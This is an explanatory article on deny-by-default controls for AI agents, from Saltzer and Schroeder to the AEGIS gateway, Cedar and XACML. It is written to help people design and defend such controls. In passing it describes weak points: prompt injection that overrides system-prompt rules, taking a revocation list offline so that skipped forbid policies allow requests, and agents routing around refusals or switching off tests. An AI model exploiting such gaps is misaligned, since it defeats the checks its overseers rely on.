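# Deny-by-default for AI agents: refusing escalation when a precondition is unmet

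## Deny-by-default and the rule on escalation

Deny-by-default is a principle of access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which parts of a system. A system that follows it permits an action only if a rule grants it and every condition of the grant is shown to hold. The idea dates from the shared computers of the 1960s. Security engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by running commands, calling other software and changing data, often without a person approving each step. The principle matters most when an agent asks for more authority than it has. A strict version refuses the request if any condition for granting it is unmet, while a looser one might keep the request waiting until the condition is met.

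A resource is anything worth protecting, such as a file, a database or a server. A permission is one allowed way of using a resource. For example, a program may have permission to read a file but not to change it. A policy is the set of rules that determines which person or program has which permission, and under what conditions.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes the arrangement as a wall around each protected object, with a guard at the door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor can show. Modern systems usually split the guard's job in two. A decision point determines whether the policy allows a request, and an enforcement point then opens the connection or refuses it.

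An access check is of little use if requests can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore asked for "complete mediation", meaning that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone's authority may have changed in the meantime. Their principle of least privilege says that each program and each user should have only the permissions the job needs, which limits what can go wrong once access is granted.

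Suppose a coding agent works for a company that sells goods online. It runs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the company's live systems, where it can edit a copy of the source code and run tests. A developer asks it to fix a fault in the checkout page. The agent writes the fix, the tests pass, and it asks for permission to deploy to production, which means installing the new code on the servers that customers use. The request goes to a policy engine, which is the decision point. The enforcement point is a deployment service that holds the only credentials for the production servers and acts only when the policy engine approves. Real coding agents already query databases and modify infrastructure, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

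### Three situations with one name

Engineers speak of deny-by-default in three different situations, and the checkout request could run into any of them.

If the policy only allows the agent to edit code and run tests, a request to deploy matches no rule, so the policy engine refuses it.

The policy engine may also crash, or take so long to respond that the deployment service times out. The outcome then depends on what the deployment service does without a response. A system fails closed if it refuses all requests when its checks break down, and fails open if it lets them through.

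The policy engine may also be running normally, with a rule that allows this agent to deploy, but one of the rule's conditions is not met. For example, nobody with enough authority may have approved the release, or the audit channel, which carries decisions and actions to a durable record, may be down. Such a condition is called a precondition, and everything that follows is about refusal when a precondition is unmet.

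These three causes of denial need different repairs. When no rule matches, someone has to decide whether the agent should have the permission at all. A crashed policy engine needs restarting, but the policy can stay the same. An unmet precondition may be one missing fact in a request that would be proper an hour later, so an outright refusal is harder to defend than when no rule matches. The causes can overlap. A dead audit channel is a fault in the checking system, but if the policy makes a working channel a condition of the grant, its failure is also an unmet precondition.

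### Fail-safe defaults

The usual source for deny-by-default is "fail-safe defaults", one of eight principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. Under this principle, designers should base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The default is no access, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions for allowing it.

Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. The credit is probably right but not certain. When they circulated a draft at MIT in October 1974, they asked readers to check its many historical attributions. A footnote in the published paper warns that many of the early ideas had spread by word of mouth or internal memorandum.

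Their main reason is that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought and get some rules wrong. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Suppose the online shop keeps a list of the tools its agent may use, and someone misspells the name of the test runner. The agent cannot run tests, its work stalls, and the developer finds out the same morning. If the shop instead lists only the tools the agent may not use, and forgets the one that alters the customer database, everything keeps working. Nobody has a reason to reread the list, at least until the agent uses that tool.

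This argument depends on somebody noticing the refusal. In 1975 that was typically a person at a terminal who could not access a file and would complain. An agent that is refused may instead look for another way to the same result, and a developer who sees only the finished work may never learn of the refusal. With agents, then, the argument holds only if the system records refusals and a person reads the record.

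The paper also contains forerunners of the precondition. Under "separation of privilege", Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, and they applied the same principle wherever two or more conditions must hold before access. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, intended to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

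Fail-safe defaults require a system to withhold access while a precondition is unmet, but they allow either denial or deferral of the request. Denial closes the request, so that a later attempt needs a new one and a full new check, while deferral leaves it open for the system to grant later. Anyone who prefers denial therefore needs a further argument. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that all eight of their principles served best as warnings. A design that violates one deserves careful review, which may find that the violation is unimportant.

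### The AEGIS rule

The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Constitution* (2026), version 0.2.0, contains the fullest statement of the strict rule. Despite its title, it is a technical specification that describes a gateway between AI agents and the systems they act on. The agent can only propose actions. The gateway decides on each proposal, and a separate layer executes what the gateway has allowed.

In AEGIS, the gateway refuses any proposal that no rule matches. If part of the checking system fails, every error path must fail closed. A request to move to a higher level of risk or authority must meet certain preconditions: sufficient authority, a clear risk classification, feasible isolation from other systems and a working audit channel. A request that cannot meet them is "denied, not deferred".

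AEGIS grades activity from Level 0, where the system only advises, to Level 5, which requires physical or network isolation and an operator present. Interacting with anything outside the sandbox starts at Level 3 and needs explicit approval, so the checkout deployment would be at Level 3 or above. It would have to pass a six-step workflow, and the gateway would refuse it if the audit channel were down.

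The AEGIS Initiative's *Article V — Deny by Default* argues for refusing escalation when a precondition is unmet, partly because a check is impossible without its preconditions. If nobody has established how risky an action is, nobody knows which rules apply to it. If the system cannot record the action, nobody can later show who authorised it. On this view, a missing precondition means that governance is absent, not just weaker. That is a good reason not to act, but a much weaker reason to close the request, because the precondition may later be met, and a new check would then be as sound as any other.

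The project also bases its rule on a principle from safety engineering, that an uncertain system should move to the state that prevents harm. In the project's account, that state is denial for an agent. Denial often does prevent harm. For example, if the company refuses to install the new checkout code, customers carry on with the old page. But if the agent tries to withdraw a faulty release that is charging customers twice, refusal lets the double charging continue. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. The door should stay closed to people outside but open for people inside who need to get out, so its safe state depends on who is using it.

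AEGIS, an independent open-source project run by Ken Tannenbaum, self-published the Constitution, and the word "constitutional" in the text carries no legal force. In an April draft paper, *Cross-Cutting Runtime Enforcement for Agentic AI*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes the accompanying software as a reference implementation and "not a production system". He supports it with a worked example and a suite of scenarios, and he identifies two gaps that the software still has to close. Scenarios that a designer writes for his own design can show that it does what he intended, but not how the rule fares in a company with outages and deadlines.

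The text is also new. The first version, dated 5 March 2026, had eight articles. Version 0.2.0 followed ten days later and added three, including those on deny-by-default and escalation. The document now asks for at least thirty days of public comment on substantive changes. Yet AEGIS Initiative counts a system that enforces only nine of the eleven articles as non-compliant, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder treated a breach of their design principles as a reason to check whether it mattered.

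### Two meanings of "escalation"

The Constitution uses the word "escalation" in two ways, and they are easy to confuse because both can apply to the same request.

In the principle on escalation, the word means a move to a higher threat level, a broader authority or a more permissive environment. The coding agent's attempt to move from its sandbox into production is an escalation in this sense. In the article on human oversight, ESCALATE is one of four possible decisions on a proposal, with ALLOW, DENY and REQUIRE_CONFIRMATION. When the gateway returns ESCALATE, it suspends the action and passes it to a human reviewer. This transfers the decision to the reviewer without anyone having sought or gained power.

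AEGIS Initiative holds that an escalation request with a failed precondition must not "route to escalation". The first "escalation" is an agent's request for more authority, and the second is human review of that request. The request gets no such review while a precondition is unmet. An operator looks into why the condition was missing, but nobody considers whether to go ahead anyway.

The same ambiguity obscures the difference between a component failure and an unmet precondition. If a component of the AEGIS checking system fails, the action may be denied or referred to a human, as long as it isn't allowed by default. If a precondition is unmet, the action must be denied. A dead audit channel could count as either, but the Constitution makes a working audit channel an explicit precondition, so the action must be denied when the channel is down.

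Security engineers also speak of "privilege escalation", which ordinarily means that an attacker or a program has gained authority that nobody meant to give it, typically without asking. From here on, "escalation" means only an agent's request to act with more authority, or in a less restricted environment, than it has now. "Referral" means sending a decision to a person or a higher authority, even in systems that label this ESCALATE.

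### Current advice for agents

The general principle, unlike the AEGIS rule, has prominent backers. In September 2026, specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, issued guidance for companies that are building or already running agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they call default-deny at the tool invocation layer the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. This layer is where a command chosen by the model becomes a real call to other software. A policy engine there checks what each call touches and what would happen if it went wrong.

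The case for putting the check at that point is that it does not depend on the model. A company can write into an agent's instructions that it must never deploy without approval, but an attacker can hide contrary instructions in a document the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. A policy engine outside the model still refuses the call. In *Agentic security*, its own post about the guidance, AWS also asks companies to authenticate and authorise every request independently, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by complete mediation. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. It sells a product for running agents that lets customers start from default-deny policies and then open up capabilities, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI Building, Not Security for AI Buildings* describes.

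A few months earlier, on 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the United States' cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its notice lists privilege escalation among the new risks. The guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists privilege first among five kinds of risk. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk tasks.

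The joint guidance names fail-safe defaults. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, lists them among developers' duties as a way to limit the damage from unexpected behaviour. The summary also lists "deny lists" and "do-not-do" rules among the guardrails for deployment, next to least privilege and isolation. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about deny lists because anything left off the list stays open. Added to a default of refusal, a deny list does no harm and gives some protection against an overly broad grant. A company that adopted the deny list without the default would be making the customer-database mistake in the form that goes unnoticed.

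Support for deny-by-default in general does not imply support for the strict rule on escalation. Help Net Security reports that the SANS and AWS guidance requires a human checkpoint for high-impact actions, however confident the system is, and lets low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Under that guidance, the checkout deployment would probably go to a release manager, who could approve it. AEGIS also requires a person to approve the deployment, but with the audit channel down, its gateway would refuse the request before it reached a reviewer.

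## How the rule decides: failed, missing and unknown preconditions

Under the AEGIS rule, a precondition is unmet if its check fails, has not been done, or gives no clear result. The gateway denies the request in all three cases.

### Six steps and four grounds for denial

AEGIS Initiative's *Article XI — Escalation Discipline* lays down a workflow of six steps. For the coding agent that wants to install its checkout fix on the production servers, they would look like this:

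1. The agent asks explicitly for permission to deploy. It may not start deploying because the situation seems to call for it.
2. The gateway reclassifies the work from the threat level of the sandbox to that of production.
3. A person with enough authority for the new level approves the request.
4. An assessment establishes what isolation the new level requires and whether it is feasible.
5. New limits replace the old ones. The agent may now use the deployment service, for example, but still not the customer database.
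6. The gateway records the state of the system before the change, including the version of the rules, the threat level and the limits in force. It also confirms that the audit channel works.

The agent may act at the higher level only after all six steps are complete. Skipping any step makes the whole escalation non-compliant. AEGIS Initiative expects the temptation to skip steps to come more from everyday pressure than from malice. For example, someone in a hurry might leave out the isolation assessment, or a second approval might seem excessive for a trusted operator.

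The article's four grounds for denial are failures of the preconditions already named: authority, threat level, isolation and the audit channel. None of them covers step 5, the new limits. AEGIS Initiative's *Article IX — Deny by Default* fills that gap. It sets four preconditions for every action, however minor: a classified threat level, a declared scope, verifiable authority and a working audit channel. This list adds scope but omits isolation, so an escalation request must meet five conditions under the two articles combined.

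The articles also place the audit check at different points. The general article puts it before the gateway evaluates any policy, while the escalation workflow puts it in the last step. A gateway that follows both will check the audit channel twice, which is sensible because the first check keeps a release manager from approving a deployment that cannot go ahead, and the second detects a channel failure that happened while the manager was deciding.

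### When the threat level is unclear

Each of the six AEGIS threat levels has its own requirements.

| Level | Name | What AEGIS allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | The system gives advice and changes nothing |
| 1 | Structured | The gateway can decide without a person |
| 2 | Execution | The agent may use tools within set limits, with a defined way to undo the results |
| 3 | External | Work outside the sandbox needs explicit approval |
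| 4 | Authority | Two people must approve, and every step must be traceable |
| 5 | Detached Execution | Physical or network isolation, an operator present, and approval from two independent people |

The threat level determines what the other checks require. Suppose the agent's deployment script installs the new checkout code and also changes the list of people who may approve releases. The first part looks like Level 3 and the second like Level 4. If one manager has approved the request, the gateway cannot determine whether that is enough, because Level 4 requires two. According to AEGIS Initiative's *Principle 2 — Explicit Threat Classification*, an agent that moves up a level without reclassification is working under the wrong rules, which is a different fault from working under weak rules.

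AEGIS Initiative gives three examples of requests that the gateway denies on entry because it cannot classify them: the request contains too little context, the system's operating mode is undefined, or the action crosses several levels without declaring it. A developer whose script is denied for crossing levels could split it in two and submit each part at its proper level.

A gateway could also round up to the higher level whenever it is in doubt. Two approvals would satisfy both Level 3 and Level 4 for the mixed script, so rounding up between those levels looks as safe as refusing and less disruptive. Rounding up to Level 5 works less well, because the network isolation that level may require could stop a deployment from reaching the production servers. Rounding up can also burden routine work with heavy approvals, and AEGIS Initiative warns that such friction gives people a reason to bypass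 the system.

Neither approach helps when the gateway makes an error it doesn't detect, because the rule protects only against uncertainty that the gateway detects. If the gateway wrongly places the deployment at Level 2 and flags no uncertainty, no precondition is treated as ambiguous or missing, and the agent may go ahead without asking anyone.

### Every check must pass

In logical form, the rule is a conjunction, a statement made of parts joined by "and" (written ∧):

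grant = level classified ∧ scope declared ∧ authority sufficient ∧ isolation feasible ∧ audit channel working

Because the rule is a conjunction, every check must pass, and a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. This is reasonable because the checks guard against different things. For example, approval from the most senior manager does not create a record of what the agent did, and keeping a perfect record does not stop a faulty script from reaching the customer database.

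Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, gives a formal version for AI agents in high-risk work. Zabolotnii calls the mandatory checks "gates". Each gate returns 1 if it passes, 0 if it fails and ⊥ if the result is unknown. The agent has permission to act under this formula:

Permit = [δ = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

Here δ is the next step that the system's policy has selected, such as "verify", "retry" or "act", and g₁ to gₙ are the gates that apply. A square bracket is true if the statement inside it holds. The statement "g₁ = 1" does not hold if the gate returned 0 or ⊥, so a failed or undetermined gate makes permission false.

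The formula depends on having the right list of gates. Zabolotnii lets a system leave out a gate as inapplicable only if the policy records the reason and the scope of the exception. Otherwise, anyone could get a request through by dropping the gate that blocks it. Programmers also need to watch for an empty list. A conjunction with no parts is true by convention, so if the list fails to load and the program reads it as empty, "all gates passed" comes out true.

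The usual alternative is a risk score. The system gives each warning signal a number m, multiplies it by a weight w, adds up the results and lets the action through if the total stays below a threshold τ:

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ < τ

Zabolotnii found such a score in the introductory documentation of a company that sells evaluation software. The score adds three signals, weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and a message is quarantined when the total reaches 0.6. A message with an 85 per cent probability of asking for someone's credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two signals are zero, so it gets through. Even a probability of 100 per cent would score only 0.45, so no single signal can trigger the quarantine. The two lighter signals together can reach only 0.55.

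Zabolotnii then compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a violation, such as a path leading out of the permitted folder, and half were harmless counterparts. Of the 63 cases that the system should have blocked, the score with the published numbers let through 56, and the conjunction let through none. Another 24 cases needed human review. The score let all of them through without review, and the conjunction let through seven. After Zabolotnii extended the checks to cover those seven, the conjunction let through none, but this is weak evidence because the new checks were designed around those cases.

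The score did badly because of its settings, though, and other settings fix it. For signals that are either on or off, Zabolotnii proves that the score and the conjunction agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes that both rules read the same signals and that each signal sometimes fires alone. With a threshold at or below that weight, any one signal is enough for a refusal, so no other result can offset it and the weights no longer affect the decision. With a higher threshold, at least one signal can fire alone without reaching it, so the score lets through a case that the conjunction refuses. For the published weights, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower.

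Neither rule can act on a problem that no check detects. Zabolotnii had another company's AI model write 124 further cases without seeing the checks or the earlier results. Of the 79 violations among them, the conjunction and the best-tuned score let through the same 35. After excluding flaws in the test and cases outside what the checks were meant to cover, 16 of 62 violations still got through. Seven of the 16 involved passwords or keys in forms that the scanner did not recognise, and eight were ways of switching off tests.

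Zabolotnii designed the gates, and nobody else can rerun the experiment because its code has not been released. The cases are also artificial, so they cannot show how often real agents would get past the checks, but none of these limitations affects the proof.

The checks must also describe the same request at the same moment. In another exercise, Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events and specified the correct outcome for each. A rule that required every check to pass, but used only the current results, got 12 right. It didn't track which version of a change a reviewer had approved, so it could accept an old approval for new content. If the coding agent edits its fix after the release manager approves it, that approval should no longer count.

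After a gate fails, Zabolotnii's scheme may retry, switch to another component, refer the decision to a person, hold in a safe state or stop, so a failed gate does not by itself determine whether the request should be closed.

### Unknown results

A check can return no result because a server times out, a field is missing from the request, or nobody has done the isolation assessment yet. Three-valued logic handles these cases by adding "unknown" to true and false.

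"A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if either part is false, and unknown otherwise. "Not A" swaps true and false but leaves unknown as it is. Suppose the release manager has approved the checkout deployment and isolation is feasible, but the audit channel does not respond. The conjunction of these three preconditions is then unknown. If the manager had rejected the deployment, the conjunction would be false whatever the state of the audit channel.

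The deployment service can only deploy or not deploy, so the system has to reduce three values to two. Deny-by-default grants the request if the result is true and denies it if the result is false or unknown. The agent gets the same refusal either way, but a false result may mean that the request was improper, while an unknown one means that the people running the system should repair a check or supply a missing fact. AEGIS Initiative preserves this difference by requiring the log to record which precondition failed, what the gateway expected and what it found.

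A check can also report success when the result is unknown. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a control system for companies' agents that they built at Aurite AI. For fifty days, a component that was supposed to verify records verified nothing and reported that it was ready. The health signal treated having no reported problems as a sign of health, so a disconnected component looked the same as a working one. If a precondition relies on a signal like that, the conjunction receives "true" instead of "unknown" and grants the request. A sound check for the audit channel would write a test entry and read it back.

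### The trap in "deny if revoked"

Treating every unknown result as false from the start is safe for a condition that must be true, such as "a manager has approved", because unknown and false both lead to denial there. But if a condition must be false, an unknown result would then satisfy it, and the rule could allow an escalation the designer meant to deny.

Suppose the online shop keeps a revocation list of credentials that it has withdrawn early, perhaps because someone stole them. The policy contains the rule "deny if the agent's credential is on the list". If the server that holds the list is unreachable, the lookup returns nothing. The program treats missing data as false, so "revoked" becomes false and the deny rule does not apply. If the request meets every other condition, the gateway grants it, even though the credential may have been stolen. An attacker who can take the list offline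 can cancel every revocation on it.

In three-valued logic, "revoked" is unknown, so "not revoked" is unknown too, and the gateway denies the request. The mistake was to turn unknown into false before applying the "not". A system should therefore keep unknown values until it has evaluated the whole condition, then deny the request if the result is still unknown.

The shop could also rewrite the condition to require evidence, granting the request only if the list server has confirmed within the last five minutes that the credential is valid. Missing data then leads to refusal even in a program that can represent only true and false.

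The same asymmetry appears in small programming choices. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), a companion paper on what data a policy checker should receive, describes a function that reduces an email address to its domain. If the address has no @ sign, the function returns an empty value, which matches no domain on a policy's list. A policy that lists permitted domains therefore blocks the email, but one that lists forbidden domains could let it through.

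### How XACML and Cedar handle errors

Policy languages differ in where they turn an unknown result into a decision. XACML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, leaves this to the enforcement point. In version 3.0, the decision point can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule matches) or Indeterminate (it could not complete the evaluation, for instance because a required attribute was missing). The standard defines a "deny-biased" enforcement point, which allows access only on Permit, and a "permit-biased" one, which refuses only on Deny and so would allow a request when the result is Indeterminate.

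Under XACML's "deny-overrides" method of combining rules, the result is Indeterminate if one rule permits a request and an error prevents the evaluation of another that might deny it. Deny-biased enforcement therefore refuses the request when the revocation list is unreachable, provided the policy's author has marked the revocation attribute as one that must be present. Otherwise XACML treats the missing attribute as an empty collection, a search for "revoked" in it returns false, and the request is permitted.

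Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, has only two final decisions, Allow and Deny. Its policies either permit or forbid. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. If a policy tries to read a missing attribute, evaluation produces an error and Cedar skips the policy.

Skipping a permit policy is safe because the request loses a possible ground for approval. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows such a policy for AgentCore, a platform for running agents. It lets a user called John process refunds, which the accompanying text limits to $500 or less. Under Cedar's rules, a request with no amount would produce an error, and John would be refused unless another policy permitted the request. The published policy also mistakenly tests for amounts below 500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. Saltzer and Schroeder expected that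 a mistake in a rule granting access would cause a refusal, which somebody would soon notice.

Skipping a forbid policy removes a ground for refusal. A test in version 4.11.0 of Cedar's source code shows that this is deliberate. In the test, one policy permits everything and another forbids everything if a certain value in the request equals 2. The request does not contain that value, and the test passes only if Cedar returns Allow. If a credential's revocation status never arrived, Cedar would likewise skip a policy that forbids deployment when the credential is revoked.

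Cedar reports errors alongside each decision, and the application may look at them and make a different decision. Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any policy produces an error. According to the documentation, they worried that an application running well on 100 policies might suddenly refuse everything because of a fault in the 101st.

That reasoning makes sense for an application that handles a constant stream of ordinary requests. It is less convincing for an agent's escalations, which should be much rarer and can do more damage. A company that uses Cedar could let ordinary requests follow the normal rule and have its deployment service refuse any escalation that returns an error. It could also put the precondition in the permit policy, or rewrite the forbid policy to block deployment unless the request contains a revocation status and that status is "valid". With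 either of these policies, missing data leads to denial. The company should test the policy by sending a request without the status, because a mistake would go unnoticed while the list server is up.

### What the checker gets to see

A gateway can refuse every request it should and still receive data it should not have, because the agent has to send information about a request before the gateway can decide on it. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that deny-by-default gives "no protection at all" against this. It controls what the agent may do, and how much data reaches the policy checker is a separate choice.

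Mistakes in that choice are also harder to notice than wrong refusals. If an engineer changes the settings to send the checker one more field, no request fails and nobody has a reason to investigate.

Suppose the coding agent attaches a configuration file containing the customer database password to its deployment request. The gateway correctly denies the request because isolation is infeasible, even though the audit channel is working. But the gateway has already received the password. If it logs requests in full, the password is also in a record that the company deliberately made hard to alter.

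Oswal and Cadeddu propose sorting the fields of each request by what a policy needs. For example, an agent may want to send an email under a policy on writing to people outside the company. The checker needs the domain of the recipient's address but not the name in front of it, so it would receive only the domain. It may also need the number of attachments, which it would receive unchanged. In the requests they studied, no policy used the subject line or the body, so these would never leave the agent's own environment. A field that nobody has classified stays there too, so disclosure is also denied by default. The log receives a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete request, so an auditor who later obtains the original can confirm that it matches.

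Oswal and Cadeddu run this design in a few private pilots and have published no measurements from them. Their first version of one of these reductions kept the identifier it was meant to remove.

Withholding data can also stop forbid rules from working. In Cedar, which Oswal and Cadeddu use, a policy that forbids an action based on a withheld field would produce an error and be skipped. Their system generates the lists of fields that policies may use and agents may send from a single definition, so the two lists cannot become inconsistent. A company that maintains the lists by hand could accidentally disable a prohibition by tightening its privacy settings.

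## Denial compared with deferral

Deny-by-default blocks the checkout deployment while a precondition is unmet, but the gateway could do this by either denying the request or deferring it. AEGIS Initiative rejects deferral outright and lists it with partial execution. But deferral takes several forms, and most of the arguments against it apply to only one.

### Three kinds of deferral

Suppose the checkout fix is ready at 2 p.m. and the audit channel is down. The gateway could hold the request until the channel accepts a test entry. It could refer the request to a person, such as the release manager, and wait for an answer. Or it could grant the request now and check later, so that the agent deploys at 2 p.m. and the system fills in the missing audit records once the channel is back.

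The new code can reach customers before the check only if the system grants the request first and checks later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) allows a version of this approach. In its design, one component decides on each action, and four sets of controls carry out the decision. They cover the network, identities, the machines that run the software, and data. A company can require all four to finish before a sensitive action starts. For a low-stakes action, it can let the agent go ahead while the data controls are still working, and reverse the action if those controls fail.

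Some actions can't be reversed. Tallam gives the example of a sent email, and asks that the policy explicitly authorise any irreversible action before an agent takes it. The online shop could reinstall its old checkout page within minutes, but it would also have to refund any customers the new code had charged twice. AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0002* (2026), which specifies the gateway's runtime behaviour, dismisses the approach: "Governance that operates after execution is documentation, not control."

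That objection does not apply to holding or referral. The same is true of AEGIS Initiative's warning that a system which fails open gradually accumulates actions nobody authorised. If the gateway holds the checkout request or refers it to the manager, nothing runs in the meantime. The case for closing the request anyway has to rest on other premises, such as these:

1. Conditions change while a request waits, so a later approval may rest on facts that are no longer true.
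2. An open request invites approval without fresh thought.
3. A broken check is a fault for an operator to repair, not a question for a reviewer.

### Conditions change during the wait

Suppose the conditions that matter to the checkout deployment change on average once in eight hours. Someone revokes a credential, for example, or changes the software on the production servers. Suppose also that the rate is constant, so a change is equally likely at any moment. The probability of at least one change during a wait of t hours is then:

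1 − e^(−t/8)

If a condition changes on average once in eight hours, the probability that it changes while a request waits two hours is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. The probability is about 3 per cent for a wait of fifteen minutes and 63 per cent for eight hours. With five independent conditions that each change at this rate, the rates add, and the probability that at least one changes within two hours is 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 71 per cent.

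These figures give the chance that the earlier check is out of date, not the chance of harm. Many changes don't affect whether the deployment is safe, and one change may be the recovery that the request is waiting for. The rate of change is also unlikely to be constant. Most changes probably happen in working hours, so the formula may overstate how stale a request is when it is held overnight and understate it when the request is held through a busy morning.

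Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, works out what happens to a waiting request in formal terms. The system has a current state s and a set P of pending requests. When it refers an action a to a supervisor, it adds the pair (s_orig, a) to P, where s_orig is the state at the time of the request, and changes nothing else. If the supervisor approves, the system makes this move:

(s_t, P) → (T(s_t, a), P without (s_orig, a))

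Here s_t is the state at the time of approval, and T(s_t, a) is the state after the action is carried out then. If the release manager approves the two o'clock request at four, the new code goes onto the servers as they are at four. The formula contains no check, so Fernandez requires the supervisor to evaluate the action again in state s_t.

A second check still leaves a gap if something can change between the check and the action. Fernandez calls a system "split" if deciding and acting are separate steps, and "atomic" if they form one indivisible step. Fernandez proves that split systems cannot guarantee safety with a counterexample in which an agent gets approval to write to a file, another agent locks the file, and the first agent writes to it anyway because its approval is already on record. A referral therefore preserves the guarantee if and only if the final check and the action are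 a single step.

This is a good reason to repeat the checks after a wait, but not to prefer denial. If the gateway denies the request at two and the agent submits a new one at four, the new request is also checked first and deployed afterwards. Fernandez classifies Cedar as split because the application acts on Cedar's decision separately. Another layer executes what the AEGIS gateway allows, so by the same definition the gateway would also be split unless a lock or transaction covered both steps.

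The remaining gap may also be very small. If the deployment starts one second after the final check, the probability of a change in between is about 1 in 29,000 on the same assumptions, compared with 22 per cent for the two-hour wait. Fernandez's theorem assumes that other processes can interfere at the worst possible moment, but Fernandez accepts that the guarantee becomes probabilistic if their timing is random.

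A human decision is hard to include in an indivisible step, because the shop would have to freeze its servers while the manager reads the request. Instead, the system can record her approval as one more fact to check, then run the full check and the deployment as a single indivisible step.

### Approval without fresh thought

A reviewer who sees that a request has passed four of its five checks may treat the last one as a formality. They may also assume someone has already vetted the request, especially if it has been in the queue all afternoon.

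AEGIS's *Principle 8 — Escalation Discipline* contains a related warning that each bypass of human approval makes the next slightly easier to rationalise. That is a reason not to skip approval, but a referral doesn't skip it, so the worry about referrals has to be that the reviewer approves carelessly.

If the gateway holds the request until the audit channel recovers and then repeats the checks by itself, the reviewer makes no new decision that carelessness could affect. Carelessness matters when a person ends the wait, or when an approval from before the wait still counts afterwards. If the manager approved the fix at two o'clock and the channel recovers at four, the shop could require approvals to be less than thirty minutes old and ask her again.

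Denial may also lead to less careful approvals. If the gateway denies the request and the agent keeps submitting new ones, the manager may see the same deployment three times in an afternoon. She could easily give the third request less thought than she would give a single deferred request. How carefully people approve requests is an empirical question that affects both designs.

The person who receives a referral may also have options besides approving or refusing the action. In Tallam's design, they can reduce the agent's permissions or modify the action. For example, a manager with doubts about the checkout fix could allow it on one server only.

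### Broken checks and difficult cases

According to AEGIS Initiative, a human reviewer decides whether to permit work at a higher level, while a failed precondition is a sign that the governance system is not working correctly. AEGIS Initiative treats these as separate problems that need different responses, and sends failed preconditions to an operator to investigate.

This is convincing for the audit channel. The release manager probably can't repair it, and if she approved the deployment while it was down, the system might have no durable record of her approval.

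This argument is less convincing for the other grounds on which AEGIS Initiative denies an escalation. If the person who approved the deployment lacks sufficient authority, nothing is broken, and a more senior colleague may be able to approve it. The threat level may be unclear because the case is difficult, though a person could classify it in a minute. Isolation may be infeasible because the job needs the network. An operator who investigated any of these could find that the gateway is working correctly.

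In Fernandez's model, the system may refuse an action only if the action is inadmissible, and referral is for cases where the system cannot tell. AEGIS Initiative would deny those cases. The two positions are compatible only if an action counts as inadmissible whenever a precondition has not been shown to hold, even if the precondition later turns out to have held.

Even when a check is broken, the premise rules out only referral to a reviewer. The gateway could hold the request while an operator repairs the audit channel, then check the request from the beginning.

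### Two designs for waiting

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing agents that act on someone's behalf. Its test environment includes rules for a hold of this kind. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the results determine one of four outcomes, shown here with examples from the online shop.

| Results of the checks | Outcome | Example |
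|---|---|---|
| At least one check fails | DENY | The release manager has rejected the fix |
| No check fails, but an unknown result needs a decision from someone with authority, and there is a route to that person | ESCALATE (referral) | It is unclear whether the deployment script is Level 3 or Level 4 |
| No check fails, and the remaining unknown results are ones the policy allows the system to wait for | HOLD | The audit channel does not respond |
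| Every check passes | ALLOW | Everything is in order |

DENY takes priority over ESCALATE, ESCALATE over HOLD, and HOLD over ALLOW, so the gateway does not wait for the audit channel if the manager has already rejected the fix.

A HOLD must record which condition is missing, what event will reactivate the request, when the wait ends, and what happens if nothing has changed by then. On expiry, the request may become a DENY, an ESCALATE or an UNRESOLVED, none of which lets the action run.

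When the deferred request resumes, the system repeats every check against the current facts. If the shop has since revoked the agent's permission to deploy, the result is DENY, even if the audit channel is working again. An approval after a referral creates or changes someone's authority and also triggers a new check, but it does not change the old decision to ALLOW.

After ALLOW but before acting, the system has to reserve any shared resource the action will use up, such as money or stock, and confirm that its information is still current. If another request has taken the resource, this one goes back to HOLD, so two waiting requests cannot both spend the same budget.

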